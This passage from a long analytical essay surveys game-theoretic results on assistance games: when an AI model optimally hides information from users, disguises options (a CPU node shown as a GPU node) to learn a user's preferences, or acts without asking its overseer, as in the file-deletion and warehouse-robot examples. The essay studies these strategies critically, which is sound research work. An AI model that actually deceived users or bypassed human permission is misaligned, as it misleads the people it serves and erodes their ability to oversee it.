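Entropy solves this problem by giving each rule a single number. The entropy of a probability distribution is −Σ P(x) log P(x), which is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all are equally likely. In the server room, using base-2 logarithms, the user's uncertainty is 1 bit without a display. It falls on average to 0.97 bits with the scrambled display, 0.72 bits with the untouched one, and 0.36 bits with the filter that blanks every false "cool".

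The proof goes through the game one time step at a time, holding earlier choices fixed. At each step, it considers the assistant's rules that still allow the pair to reach the best possible reward, and chooses one that minimizes the human's average entropy about the next state. The average assumes that she acts at random, so every action she might take counts. A minimum exists because entropy varies continuously with the rule and the set of rules is closed and bounded.

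No optimal rule can be strictly more informative, because it would leave the human with strictly lower entropy. A suboptimal rule with the same effects on the world and on reward can't be strictly more informative either, because the human could garble its signal and do as well as before, which would make the rule optimal.

The rule chosen in the proof may still interfere at the action level. Emmons and colleagues describe a display that shows a random number between −20 and 0 when it is cold and between 0 and 40 when it is warm. The assistant has better information about the temperature and can overwrite the display with any number in that range. Setting the display to 12 destroys the original signal, so that action interferes when considered alone. But an assistant that chooses the number based on what it knows can tell the human much more than "cold" or "warm".

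The user may not be able to interpret the signal, though. The natural choice would be to show the expected temperature, but Emmons and colleagues leave open whether that meets the policy-level definition. Some other code might convey more of the assistant's knowledge with the same numbers. A user who knew that code would be better informed, but one who took 12 to mean 12 degrees could be badly wrong. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the signal is informative to someone who knows the code.

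### Letting the assistant talk

An assistant that can write messages has better ways to communicate than hiding entries from a list. Theorem 4.5 adds a channel from the assistant to the human that can carry everything the assistant observes. Using the channel does not reduce the reward or affect anything else in the game. At least one optimal pair of policies then has an assistant that never interferes at the action level and a human who observes naively. In the version example, the assistant leaves the list alone and writes "install version 2".

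The proof turns this game into the earlier one by having the assistant report, at each step, everything it has observed. The human then has all the assistant's information and knows its policy, so she can work out what it would have hidden and when. The rest of the proof follows that of Theorem 4.2.

Emmons and colleagues doubt that real channels are this good, because messages take time and effort to read, and the human may misunderstand them or be unable to act on them. They therefore expect interference to matter in practice even when the assistant can send text. In the three-version case, if reading a message lowers the user's payoff by even 0.01, the message yields 0.99 while the filter yields 1, so every optimal pair again involves hiding entries.

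When the penalty is that small, though, a user might reasonably prefer the message, because she can still check the full list and notice if the assistant is wrong about compatibility. This benefit doesn't count in the model unless the designer includes it in the reward.

### Information in games with several players

Economists have studied for decades how information can hurt people who interact with each other. Wheeler gives a two-player example from Martin Osborne's game theory textbook. Neither player knows which of two equally likely states holds. The second player has a safe option and two gambles, each right in a different state. When she doesn't know the state, she takes the safe option, the first player cooperates, and both earn 2.

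Now suppose she learns the state and the first player knows she has. She would always take the winning gamble, which would leave him with nothing if he cooperated, so he protects himself. He earns 1 and she earns at most 1.5, which is less than each would have earned if she had not learned the state.

A player can be worse off with more information because the other player knows she has it. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, argues that comparing her payoffs with and without the information compares two different games. When both situations are part of one larger game, a player who alone receives better information is never worse off at equilibrium.

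An informed outsider can also exploit such effects. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, study a "maven" who knows something relevant to a game he does not play in. They work out which outcomes he can make the game's only equilibrium by choosing what to tell the players. Emmons and colleagues cite this work for the point that when interests compete, making a fact common knowledge can leave every player worse off.

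Shared interests do not entirely remove the problem. Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, show that information can help both players, help only the one who receives it, help only the other, or hurt both. Some of these effects appear even in coordination games. One reason is that a game can have several equilibria, and better-informed players may still settle on a bad one. The user and assistant do this in the log case if she never runs the experiment and it never turns on logging.

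Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003), in *Positive value of information in games*, identify a class of games in which more information is good for every player. In these games, one reachable combination of payoffs is at least as good for every player as any other. That combination is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium with coarser information gives any player more. Games with a common reward belong to this class because the highest shared reward is best for everyone. The condition is also necessary in the sense that, for any range of payoffs without such a combination, there is a game in which a player strictly prefers an equilibrium with less information.

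The guarantee concerns the best equilibrium, which supports Emmons and colleagues' focus on optimal pairs. The earlier results cover only games where all players move once, at the same time. In an assistance game, the players act over many steps and can change what each other sees, so hiding an entry can serve as a message.

In *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests*, Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010) also study players who want the same thing, and rank information by the highest payoff it makes possible. They point out that signals inform players about the world and can also help them coordinate. Emmons and colleagues' definitions measure only what a signal reveals about the world, which leaves a gap in Theorem 4.7.

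Suppose the assistant in the server room has a private thermometer that is right 80% of the time. It can show the user its reading or open a shutter that lets only her see whether the room is hot. Each of them then sets a switch to "cool" or "hot" without communicating further. They earn 1 if both switches are right and nothing if both are wrong, and they lose 100 if the switches differ. If the assistant shows its reading, both can follow it and earn 0.8 on average. If it opens the shutter, she knows the truth but not what the assistant read, so the best they can do is agree on one setting in advance, which earns ½ on average.

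The human learns the most about the room when the assistant always opens the shutter, so every other rule, including every rule that earns 0.8, interferes at the policy level. The theorem, taken literally, is false for this game. The proof relies on her inventing a thermometer reading from what she sees through the shutter, but that reading would match the assistant's real one only 68% of the time.

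The argument works again if the state includes everything the assistant has observed, because a signal that the human makes up to fit the state then also fits the assistant's observations. Theorem 4.2 needs the same repair for games in which the action that shows the human more shows the assistant less.

### Hiding things from an attacker

All these theorems leave out third parties with opposing interests. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI whose goal is to help a defender but which can only give advice that an attacker also hears. In one of the paper's games, the world is in one of four equally likely states. In the first two, only the defender's choice matters, and she wins if she picks the correct one of two options. In the other two, only the attacker's choice matters, and he wins if he picks correctly.

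Without advice, both sides guess and the defender wins half the time. If the AI always announces the state, she wins in the first two states and loses in the other two, so she still wins half the time. The AI does better by announcing the state only when it is one of the first two. She then wins every time in those states and half the time in the others, or ¾ of the time overall. The AI's silence in the other two states does not hurt her, because she could not have used the announcement.

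An informed AI can also harm the defender it is trying to help. In another of their games, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker does not know which. Without the AI, he chooses a minor attack, and she earns 2. If an AI knows her strength and can prove it to him, it will do so whenever she is strong, because he then leaves her alone and she earns 3. But he will now take the AI's silence to mean that she is weak and launch a major attack, and she loses 10. On average, she loses 3.5 with the AI instead of earning 2 without it.

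The human would be better off if the AI could commit in advance to saying nothing. Otherwise, the AI always has a reason to speak when she is strong. The same problem can arise when it speaks to her in private. In a third game, the AI's help lowers her payoff from 3 to 2, because the attacker expects her to be well informed and changes his plan.

The AI in these games has a different reason to hide information than the assistant in the version example, which shortens the list to tell the user something. In the four-state game, the AI withholds the state to keep it from the attacker, and the defender stays ignorant as a side effect. An assistant whose output others can read could have both reasons at once.

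### Optimal pairs that hide things anyway

Theorems 4.2, 4.5 and 4.7 show that an optimal pair without interference exists, but other optimal pairs for the same game may include interference. For example, suppose a failed run in the log case carries no penalty. The user then runs the experiment whatever the log shows, and the average payoff is ½ with or without the log. Leaving logging off is still interference, but it is now part of an optimal pair.

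Training that rewards only the result would give the assistant no reason to prefer either pair. The user might still want the log, for instance to find out why installations keep failing. If the reward does not include this preference, a developer has to provide for it separately, perhaps with a small bonus for keeping her informed.

Training may also end before reaching an optimal pair. The algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues guarantee 63% of the best fixed pair's reward, but they approach that share only gradually. Over T rounds, the total shortfall from it grows roughly as T^¾, or roughly as √T if the two players agree at the start on a code that links sequences of the human's actions to policies for the assistant. In the original log case, where a failed run carries a penalty of 2, an assistant could leave logging turned off a third of the time and still earn two thirds of the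 best possible reward.

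## Proofs about a human who chooses naively or makes errors

When the assistant has no private information, some optimal pair of policies involves no hiding, but this guarantee applies only if the human follows her policy in that pair. Real users often choose whatever suits them at the moment, and they sometimes choose wrongly. An assistant that takes such a user's behavior as given may do better by hiding things from her, even when it has no private information to convey.

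Developers are likely to encounter the problem in this form. *AssistanceZero*, for example, starts with a fixed policy for the human and searches for the assistant's best response. Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that fixing the human's policy turns the game into a single-agent problem in which the human is part of the environment.

### Disguising a choice to learn a preference

In an example from Emmons and colleagues, a user wants to run a job on a cluster and can choose between two of its machines, called nodes. The choice is either between a GPU node and a CPU node, or between two CPU nodes, one AMD and one Intel. She cares a lot about GPU versus CPU and a little about AMD versus Intel, but the assistant knows neither preference. It watches her choose and later must pick a GPU or CPU node for her.

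Her own choice earns 1 if she gets the kind she favors and 0 otherwise. The assistant's later choice earns 10 if it is right and 0 otherwise. Suppose both nodes are CPU nodes and each of her preferences is equally likely to go either way. If the assistant shows her the true specifications, she picks her favorite brand and earns 1. The assistant learns nothing about her GPU preference from this pick, so it has to guess later and earns 5 on average.

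The assistant can instead make one of the CPU nodes look like a GPU node. The human then picks according to her stronger preference, and the assistant learns what it needs to know from her choice. She gets her favorite brand only half the time, so the disguise loses half a point now but gains 5 points later.

| What happens when both nodes are CPU nodes | Her choice | Assistant's later choice | Total |
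|---|---|---|---|
| True display, she picks her favorite brand | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Disguised display, she picks by GPU or CPU | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| True display, she uses her pick as a code for GPU or CPU | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| True display, and she tells the assistant her preference at no cost | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The disguise is worthwhile if the assistant is less than 95% sure of her preference. If it assigns probability p to her more likely preference, learning the truth is worth 10(1 − p) points, which exceeds the half point lost when p is below 95%. Once it has learned her preference, it has no reason to disguise the same choice again.

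The trick works even on a user who knows about it. If all four arrangements of nodes are equally likely and the assistant disguises every pair of CPU nodes, a display showing one GPU node and one CPU node is true half the time. When it is false, her two options are equally good on average, so she might as well choose as if it were true. A user who knows about the trick can have calibrated beliefs, but one who trusts a false display believes in a GPU node that doesn't exist, which is much closer to ordinary deception than an empty log is.

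### Why the honest alternative needs a code

Proposition 5.2 shows that in some games, the assistant interferes at both the action level and the policy level in every optimal pair where the human acts naively, and at least one such pair exists. This remains true if the assistant has no private information, or if it can send the human any message.

This doesn't contradict Theorem 4.2, because the cluster game has an optimal pair without interference. In that pair, when faced with two CPU nodes, the user picks node 1 if she prefers GPUs and node 2 if she prefers CPUs, regardless of brand. The assistant infers her preference from her choice and earns its 10 points later.

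Nobody would do this without arranging it first. The person making paperclips in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example also gives up a little reward to teach her assistant, but she chooses between the same goods it will later make, so the meaning of her choice is fairly clear. A choice between AMD and Intel has no natural connection with GPUs. The reverse code would work equally well, and if the user and the assistant used opposite codes, the assistant would pick the wrong node every time. They would then earn 0.5 in total, compared with 6 if they used no code.

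### Asking her

With unlimited communication channels in both directions, the assistant could ask the human for her preferences instead of interfering. Theorem 5.3 shows that some optimal pair then has a human who observes and acts naively and an assistant that does not interfere at either level. She reports her preferences, so her choices no longer have to reveal them, and the assistant reports what it has observed, as in Theorem 4.5. A channel only from the assistant to the human would not be enough, because she could not answer its questions.

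As stated, the theorem needs one more condition. Suppose that in the log case, opening the log reduces the user's reward by 0.1, and the assistant cannot see whether the installation worked. Opening the log doesn't change the machine and has a lower immediate reward than leaving it closed, so a user who acts naively never opens it. She then leaves the experiment alone and earns 0, when she could have earned ½ − 0.1 = 0.4. Messages don't help, because neither player knows whether the installation worked. The theorem holds if choices that leave the world unchanged can reveal her preferences but cannot uncover new facts, which is probably what the definition of acting naively was meant to assume.

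In reply to the objection, Emmons and colleagues say that asking is reasonable when the assistant has one decision to make, but that they have in mind assistants that make many, where asking each time would be cumbersome. This reply is only partly convincing, because the human's preferences are fixed throughout the game, so one answer about GPUs would serve for every later job. Asking also lets her keep her favorite brand. In the cluster example, asking beats the disguise unless the trouble of answering is worse for her than losing half a point, which is half of what she gains from getting the right brand of processor.

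The reply is stronger if the assistant needs to learn hundreds of small preferences, since a questionnaire that long would be a burden. But each disguise would then leave her somewhat worse off too. The model also leaves out what happens when she notices that her GPU job ran on a CPU.

### A summary that hides the stakes

Human errors can give the assistant another reason to hide information. Suppose a user is choosing between two flags, which are options that change what a terminal command does. One flag is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, but she doesn't know which flag is better. The assistant can show her the full manual page, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which identifies the better flag but not how much better it is. The assistant doesn't know the values when it chooses what to show, so neither player has private information.

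A perfect chooser would earn 4 on average with either text. But suppose the user is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, so that she picks the better flag with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is the difference in expected value as she sees it. With the full page the gap is 7 half the time and 1 the other half, and she earns

½ × 7 × 0.9991 + ½ × 1 × 0.7311 ≈ 3.862

With the summary she always sees a gap of 4, the average value of the better flag, and earns

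4 × 0.9820 ≈ 3.928

The summary therefore increases her reward by 0.066, or less than 2%. When the good flag is worth 7, her error rate rises from 0.1% to 1.8%, which loses her 0.060 on average. But when the good flag is worth only 1, her error rate falls from 27% to 1.8%, which gains her 0.125. The net gain recovers nearly half of the reward she was losing to errors.

The proof of Theorem 4.2 requires that the user could ignore the sizes and do as well as with the summary. A user who plays her half of an optimal policy pair could do this, but a Boltzmann-rational user can't, because she chooses less reliably once she knows that little is at stake.

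### When reliability favors hiding

Proposition 6.3 extends the example to humans of any reliability. For any β above zero, there is a game in which neither player has private information, yet the assistant interferes at both levels whenever it best responds to a Boltzmann-rational human. The proof rescales the rewards, because dividing β by ten and multiplying all the rewards by ten does not change the human's choices. A user with β = 0.1 therefore gains from the summary if the better flag is worth 10 or 70 instead of 1 or 7.

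With the rewards held fixed, β matters a great deal. The table applies the same formula to the original flags.

| β | Full page | Summary | Gain from the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.601 | 2.395 | −0.206 |
| 0.3 | 3.405 | 3.074 | −0.331 |
| 1 | 3.862 | 3.928 | 0.066 |
| 1.5 | 3.909 | 3.990 | 0.081 |
| 3 | 3.976 | 4.000 | 0.024 |

The preference switches at β ≈ 0.77. The gain from the summary peaks at about 0.086, near β = 1.3, then shrinks towards zero as her errors disappear.

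Proposition E.1 proves that, for any single decision, showing the human more is never worse when β is small enough. A human with β near zero chooses almost at random, and as β increases from zero, her reward initially rises at a rate equal to the variance of the options' expected values. Extra information helps her because it increases this variance on average. With the summary, the expected values are 4 and 0, which have a variance of 4. With the full page, the variance is 12.25 when the gap between the values is 7 and 0.25 when the gap is 1, or 6.25 on average.

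Proposition E.2 concerns extra information that reveals how much better the best option is but never changes which option is best. A human who is reliable enough (large enough β) does better without this information. The inequality printed in the proposition points the other way, but the proof and the surrounding discussion establish this direction. The odds of an error fall exponentially as the gap in value between the options grows, so a reliable human's rare errors happen almost entirely when the gap is small. If the size of the gap is hidden, she chooses as if it were average, even when it is small. At β = 3, her loss from errors is almost a thousand times as large with the full page as with the summary, although it is still only 0.024.

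The condition about the best option is essential. In the CUDA case, the user can learn from the log whether to run the experiment at all, so a reliable user always does better with it.

Between these extremes, when there are two options and the user knows which is better, the effect of hiding the size of the gap between them depends on how reliably she picks the better one. If the worse option is worth 0 and the better one x, her average reward is x / (1 + exp(−βx)). As x grows, this curve bends upwards until βx reaches about 2.4, where she picks correctly about 92% of the time, and bends downwards after that. Hiding the size of the gap therefore helps her if she would pick correctly at least that often at every possible gap, and hurts her if she would pick correctly less often than that at every possible gap. At β = 1, the gaps of 1 and 7 lie on opposite sides of the point where the bend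 changes, so the full calculation is needed to tell whether hiding the size helps.

The assistant also has to know β to choose correctly between the summary and the full page. Showing the summary to the wrong user can lose up to 0.34, about four times the most it can gain with the right one. An assistant that always shows the full page gets at least 98% of what it could get by knowing β, while one that always shows the summary may get only 89%. At least in this example, an assistant unsure of its user's reliability therefore has good reason to show her everything.

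### Platforms that hide things from unreliable users

Economists call Boltzmann choice "logit quantal response", and some have studied what to disclose to people who choose this way. *Less Rational, More Transparent* (Feng, Ho and colleagues, 2026) gives its own example in which such a person does worse with more information. One action is worth 5 in a quarter of cases and 3 in another quarter, the other action is worth 4 in the remaining half, and a wrong choice earns nothing. With β = log 2 ≈ 0.69, she earns 64/17 ≈ 3.765 if she learns only which action is better, and 2110/561 ≈ 3.761 if she also learns how much it is worth. Hiding the better action's value again helps, but only by about a tenth of one percent.

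In Feng and colleagues' main model, the information comes from a platform that always wants the user to take the same action, such as buying a product or accepting a trip, whether or not it is good for her. The platform's best policy is to put all sufficiently good options under one badge and describe the rest individually. If users are fully rational, it gives the badge to as many poor options as it can while keeping a user who sees the badge just willing to buy. A user who makes logit errors would buy only half the time with that badge, so the platform does better with a more selective one. Feng and colleagues prove that the platform should give less rational users at least as much information as more rational ones, and that the change leaves users no worse off.

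The manual page follows the same pattern, since the less reliable reader gets the full page and the more reliable one gets the summary. But the platform hides things to sway people, which may leave a fully rational user worse off, while the assistant's summary would make no difference to such a user. Human error gives a platform a reason to hide less, but it is the only reason for an assistant with no private information to hide anything from a user who would otherwise play her half of an optimal pair.

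An earlier version of this work, *Rationality-Robust Information Design* (Feng, Ho and Tang, 2022), also covers senders whose payoff depends on the state of the world, as an assistant's does. The simple badge is then no longer optimal. If the sender doesn't know β, no disclosure policy can guarantee it any fixed share of what it could have earned had it known β, even with only two states. This result may not carry over to assistants, because the sender in that model still never prefers the other action, whereas an assistant wants whichever action is right for the user. But it suggests that the 98% in the flag example depends on the particular numbers.

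### Whether people make this kind of error

In the example from Emmons and colleagues, the user does better with the summary only because it leaves out the size of the gap. They motivate the example by saying that the manual page is long and complicated, and so easier to misinterpret, but their calculation doesn't include length. A one-line manual page, "flag 2 is better by 1", would give the same 27% error rate, and a hundred-page manual that said no more than the summary would do no harm.

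There is good evidence for the part of the model that the result does use, which is that errors are more common when options are close in value. *Stochastic heuristics for decisions under risk and uncertainty* reviews evidence that people choose more consistently the more strongly they prefer one option, both in gambles and in choices between sooner and later rewards. In an experiment described in *The formation of preference in risky choice*, people choosing between lotteries tended to pick the one with the higher expected value, and took longer when the expected values were close.

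But the same experiment included trials in which one lottery had both the larger prize and the better odds, and participants chose it 97% of the time. The gaps in value may also have been larger in those trials, but people seem to find a choice easy when one option is better in every way. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) builds on this idea with a model in which errors depend on the difference in value relative to how hard the options are to compare. Options are easiest to compare when there is no tradeoff between them. The manual page states that one flag is worth 1 and the other 0, so this model would predict few errors, and there would be little reason left to hide the size.

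*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives the Boltzmann formula from axioms, including the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding a third option leave the relative odds of the first two unchanged. The paper offers the derivation as a justification for using the formula as a design choice in machine learning, but the axiom is doubtful as a description of people. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, adding an option can change how people choose between two others if it is easy to compare with one and hard to compare with the other.

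The user may make more errors when the stakes are small because she isn't trying as hard. In 2015 the economists Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay derived logit choice from a theory of people who ration their attention. If the user is doing this, a 27% error rate over a reward of 1 may be a sensible way to save attention. An assistant that hides the stakes gets her to take as much care over a trivial decision as over an average one.

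In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) study a well-meaning adviser of this kind, who cares about how good the person's decisions are but not about the effort she spends on them. They find that full information is always best if there is only one issue to learn about. When there are several, withholding some information can steer her attention to the rest. The manual page has two issues: which flag is better and by how much.

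A follow-up by Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), *Optimal Attention Management*, works through the case of a teacher preparing a student for an exam. The right answer to each question is "true", "false" or "uncertain", and the student loses more marks the further his answer is from the right one. If attention takes little effort, the teacher may do best to present some clearly true or false statements as uncertain. If it takes more, she may do best to present some uncertain statements as leaning towards true or false. In both cases the student gets better marks because he pays more attention to the information that remains.

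The student in this model can ignore anything he is told, so he is never worse off with more information available, once we count his effort as well as his marks. In an assistance game, the assistant and the user share one reward. If that reward includes the user's effort, an assistant facing this sort of inattention has no reason to hide anything. If the assistant hides information because the reward omits her effort, the fault is in the reward, which leaves out something she cares about.

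A long manual page is a different kind of burden, since the human has to read through it to find the part she needs. Lipnowski and colleagues contrast their model with one by Bloedel and Segal (2021), in which the effort goes into deciphering the message. If reading the page takes effort and the reward counts that effort, giving her the summary can be better for everyone. But the page and the summary then affect immediate reward differently, so giving her the summary may not count as interference.

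Easy-to-read information may not help people when the provider's interests conflict with theirs. *Attention Manipulation* (2017), a study of how firms exploit limited attention, finds that if regulators require easy-to-understand information, firms respond by making their products more complicated, which can cancel the benefit. An assistant that shares the user's goals would have no reason to do this.

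One could also put length into the Boltzmann model by letting β vary. Standard RLHF treats β as a fixed noise level, but *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes changing it so that comparisons likely to reflect bias carry less weight. Suppose β is 1 when the human reads a summary and ½ when she reads a long page, and that both texts say only which flag is better. She earns 3.93 with the summary and 3.52 with the long page. The difference is about six times the gain in the published example, so length could be a much stronger reason to summarize than small stakes are. But it is a weaker reason to hide anything, because the assistant could put the summary at the top of the page and leave the rest below for her to read if she wants.

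## Proofs about deferring to a human who knows less

So far, the assistant has controlled what the human sees and left the final choice to her. If it knows things that she doesn't, it may do better by making the choice itself. This matters for safety because people often count on being able to stop an AI system before it does something harmful.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the standard model of this decision. An assistant can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow or forbid it. Suppose the assistant thinks the action is equally likely to be worth 4 or −2 to the human, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. Waiting is worth 2 on average if the human knows the action's value, because she allows it only when that value is 4. The paper proves that an assistant with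 the human's goals never does worse by waiting for a rational human, and does strictly better whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

The human in this game knows everything the assistant knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention in a footnote that the two might have different information about the world, but they discuss only the case where the human knows a fact that the assistant doesn't.

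### Deleting files on an unknown system

Garber and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the AI conference AAAI in 2025, give each player a private observation. In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant has obtained code for the job from another agent, and only the assistant knows whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

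| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code yields 0. Running modern code on version 1.0 crashes the computer, while running legacy code on version 2.0 only fails to delete the files.

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code but can't say which kind it has. On version 1.0, running it is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so the user refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. Their expected payoff is ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1.

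Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user answers as before, and they earn

¼ × 3 + ¼ × (−1) + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 5 = 7/4

This is the only optimal pair of policies. All of the improvement comes from legacy code on version 1.0, which the user would have wrongly refused. The assistant still needs her judgment about modern code, because the two of them would earn only ½ if the assistant never asked her.

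If the assistant could tell the human which code it had, she would always choose correctly and they would earn 2. The assistant bypasses her because it can ask for her decision but can't tell her which code it has.

### When one player knows everything the other knows

Garber and colleagues call a player's observations redundant if they depend on the state of the world only through what the other player observes. For example, an assistant that sees only a blurred copy of the user's screen has redundant observations. They prove that some optimal pair of policies has the assistant always wait if its observations are redundant, and that some optimal pair has it never wait if the human's are. The better-informed player can work out what the other would contribute and make the decision alone, even if neither knows the full state.

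The second half of this result is less alarming than it sounds, because it applies only to an assistant that knows everything the human knows, including what she wants. In this model the human's observations include her own preferences, so a robot with better sensors than its owner does not qualify if it is still unsure of her goals.

Free communication has the same effect, as in the theorems about optimal play. If the assistant can report everything it observes, it always waits in some optimal pair of policies. If the human can report everything they observe, the assistant never waits in some optimal pair. When both can, the two arrangements yield the same shared payoff.

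### Better information, fewer questions

One might hope to make an assistant defer more by informing the user or by restricting what the assistant knows. Garber and colleagues show that either step can have the opposite effect. In a variant of the file-deletion game, the user's computer runs one of three versions and the code is one of two types, with all six combinations equally likely:

| | Type A code | Type B code |
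|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user sees only the first digit of the version number, she refuses on 1.0 and 1.1, where running the code loses ¾ on average, and agrees on 2.0. The assistant does best by always asking, and they earn 1.

If she sees the full number, her best rule is to refuse on 1.0 and agree on 1.1 and 2.0. This is always right for type B code, but with type A code she turns down a gain of 1 on 1.0 and accepts a loss of 2 on 1.1. The assistant therefore runs type A code without asking and asks only about type B. They now earn 4/3, but the assistant asks half as often as before. If it had kept asking every time, they would have earned 7/6.

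Restricting what the assistant can observe can also make it ask less often and lower the payoff. In another example, an assistant offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code, at the risk of introducing new ones. The fix is worth 2, 3 or 4 to a novice with few, some or many bugs, and −4, −1 or 2 to an expert. Only the programmer knows her skill level. An assistant that can tell all three amounts apart asks when there are few or some bugs and goes ahead when there are many, which earns the highest possible average payoff, 11/6. An assistant that can't distinguish "some" from "many" goes ahead in both cases, because an expert's refusals would lose more when there are many bugs than they would save when there are some. It asks in one third of cases instead of two thirds, and the average payoff falls to 5/3.

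Letting the assistant send a limited set of messages can also make it defer less. Garber and colleagues describe a game in which the assistant sees one of three signals, two of them rare, and mistakes after a rare signal are very harmful. With no messages, the assistant always asks the human, who agrees only when the action is safe whatever the signal was. If the assistant can send one of two messages, the best joint strategy uses them to tell the rare signals apart. The human can then agree more often, but her answers become slightly worse for the common signal, so the assistant stops asking when it sees that signal. If each rare signal occurs 1% of the time, the assistant goes from always asking to asking in 2% of cases. With three messages, it could report every signal, and always asking would be optimal again.

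With the published payoffs for this game, an assistant that has two messages and always waits does as well as one that bypasses the human, so the example doesn't quite prove the claim. If one of the payoffs is raised by half, bypassing the human earns 9.875 instead of 9.75, a gain of about 1%, but she loses almost all of her control.

Another of their examples removes the human's ability to send the assistant a message. When she can send one of two messages, the assistant waits in 40% of cases and acts without permission in 20%. When she can't, it waits in only 20% of cases but switches itself off in all the others. Counting the drop in waiting as a loss of control is misleading, because how often an assistant waits is a poor measure of safety unless we also know what it does when it doesn't wait.

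In optimal play, the expected payoff never falls when either player gains information or messages. Garber and colleagues derive the result for information from the work of Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya on games with common interests. They explain the changes in deference through the sets of states in which the pair can arrange to act. New information makes new sets possible, and the best of these may require the assistant to wait more or less. With the full version number, for example, the pair can run the code in every state except the one that loses 5, but only if the assistant handles type A code alone.

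### A user who learns nothing from being asked

A user who knows that the assistant asks only about modern code can infer from a question that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues also study a user who ignores this kind of evidence and decides as if the assistant always asked. They cite experiments in which people who can't coordinate beforehand think only one or two steps ahead about what others will do. Finding an optimal pair of strategies for the assistant and user is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for large games, but an efficient algorithm can find the assistant's best response to a user who ignores the evidence.

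She gives the same answers as the optimal user in the version and bug-fixing examples, so those results don't depend on subtle reasoning by the human. But more information can now lower the payoff.

Suppose there are three equally likely situations. An action is worth 1 in the first, either 2 or −3 with equal probability in the second, and −4 in the third. Only the assistant knows which value the action would have in the second situation, but it doesn't know which situation holds. A user who can tell the situations apart allows the action only in the first, because it loses ½ on average in the second. She and the assistant then earn ⅓ on average. If she can't tell the first two apart, she expects the action to be worth ¼ and allows it in both. The assistant then asks her only if the action would be worth 2 in the second situation and otherwise switches itself off, so they earn ½ on average.

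An assistant that could make the first two situations indistinguishable to the user would therefore have a reason to do so, much as it had a reason to hide the stakes from a user who makes errors. But if the user knew that the assistant asked only when the second situation was favorable, they could have full information and still allow the action in both situations. The user and assistant would then earn ½ without the assistant hiding anything.

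### A warning that the operator ignores

In Tong's oversight game, published in July 2026, a human who ignores this kind of evidence can suffer an avoidable accident. A warehouse robot proposes to take an item from a top shelf at high speed. If the rack is sound, the retrieval is worth 430 on average, mostly because it is faster. If a shelf bracket is giving way, the retrieval is worth −840, because the stack will probably topple. The robot's sensors detect whether the bracket is failing, but the operator knows only that there is a 30% chance that it is. The robot can go ahead, in which case she can't intervene, or it can ask first, which reduces the payoff by 100. If it asks, she can let it proceed or stop it without reducing the payoff further.

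By her estimate, the retrieval is worth

0.7 × 430 + 0.3 × (−840) = 301 − 252 = +49

She would want to stop it only if the chance of a bad bracket were above 430/(430 + 840), or about 0.34, so at 0.30 she lets it proceed.

Suppose the bracket is giving way, and she would not take a question from the robot as evidence that it is. If the robot asks, she allows the retrieval and they lose 940 on average, compared with 840 if it doesn't ask. So a robot that shares her goals and knows about the danger does best by going ahead without asking. Neither of them can do better by changing policy alone, so they are stuck, as are the user who never runs the experiment and the assistant that never turns on logging.

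They can avoid the accident if both know that the robot asks only when the bracket is bad. A question then raises the operator's probability that the bracket is bad from 0.30 to 1, so she stops the retrieval and they lose 100 instead of 840. In Tong's example, the robot gives a 50% chance that she minds toppled stacks. If she doesn't mind them, she would never want to stop the retrieval. Asking is worthwhile if the chance that she minds is above 100/840, or about 12%. Averaged over good and bad brackets, the robot's questions gain 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per proposal. Rarer hazards make this gain smaller but don't change whether the robot should ask about them.

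Real warnings include false alarms, which make a question weaker evidence. Weak evidence is enough for the operator here, because her 30% is already close to the threshold. If the robot asked about every bad bracket, she would intervene as long as it asked about fewer than 84% of the good ones. If only 1% of brackets were bad, she would begin to ignore it once it asked about more than 2% of the good ones. A robot that is usually safe therefore needs a much lower rate of false alarms for the operator to act on its warnings. Tong similarly suggests designing the interface so that questions are rare enough to be informative.

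The operator can also learn from experience if the same hazard persists over many rounds. With a bad bracket, a single retrieval always changes her mind, because even a normal pick is twice as likely with a bad bracket as with a good one, and seeing it raises her probability of a bad bracket to 46%. But a retrieval with a bad bracket loses them 840 on average. Tong also considers a robot that asks even though the operator will ignore the question in the current round, so that she believes the robot in the next. This can be better than never asking, but in the warehouse it would waste 100, because the retrieval goes ahead anyway and is enough to change her mind.

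The robot in this model can't drop its own proposal, which would be an obvious remedy. The assistant in Garber and colleagues' game can switch itself off, and a robot with that option would not need the operator to hold any particular belief. If dropping the proposal carried no penalty, it would be better than asking unless an operator who didn't mind toppled stacks valued the dangerous retrieval at more than 200. Tong's result is therefore most relevant to systems in which a fixed policy generates the proposals and only a human can block them.

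### Rewarding the assistant for waiting

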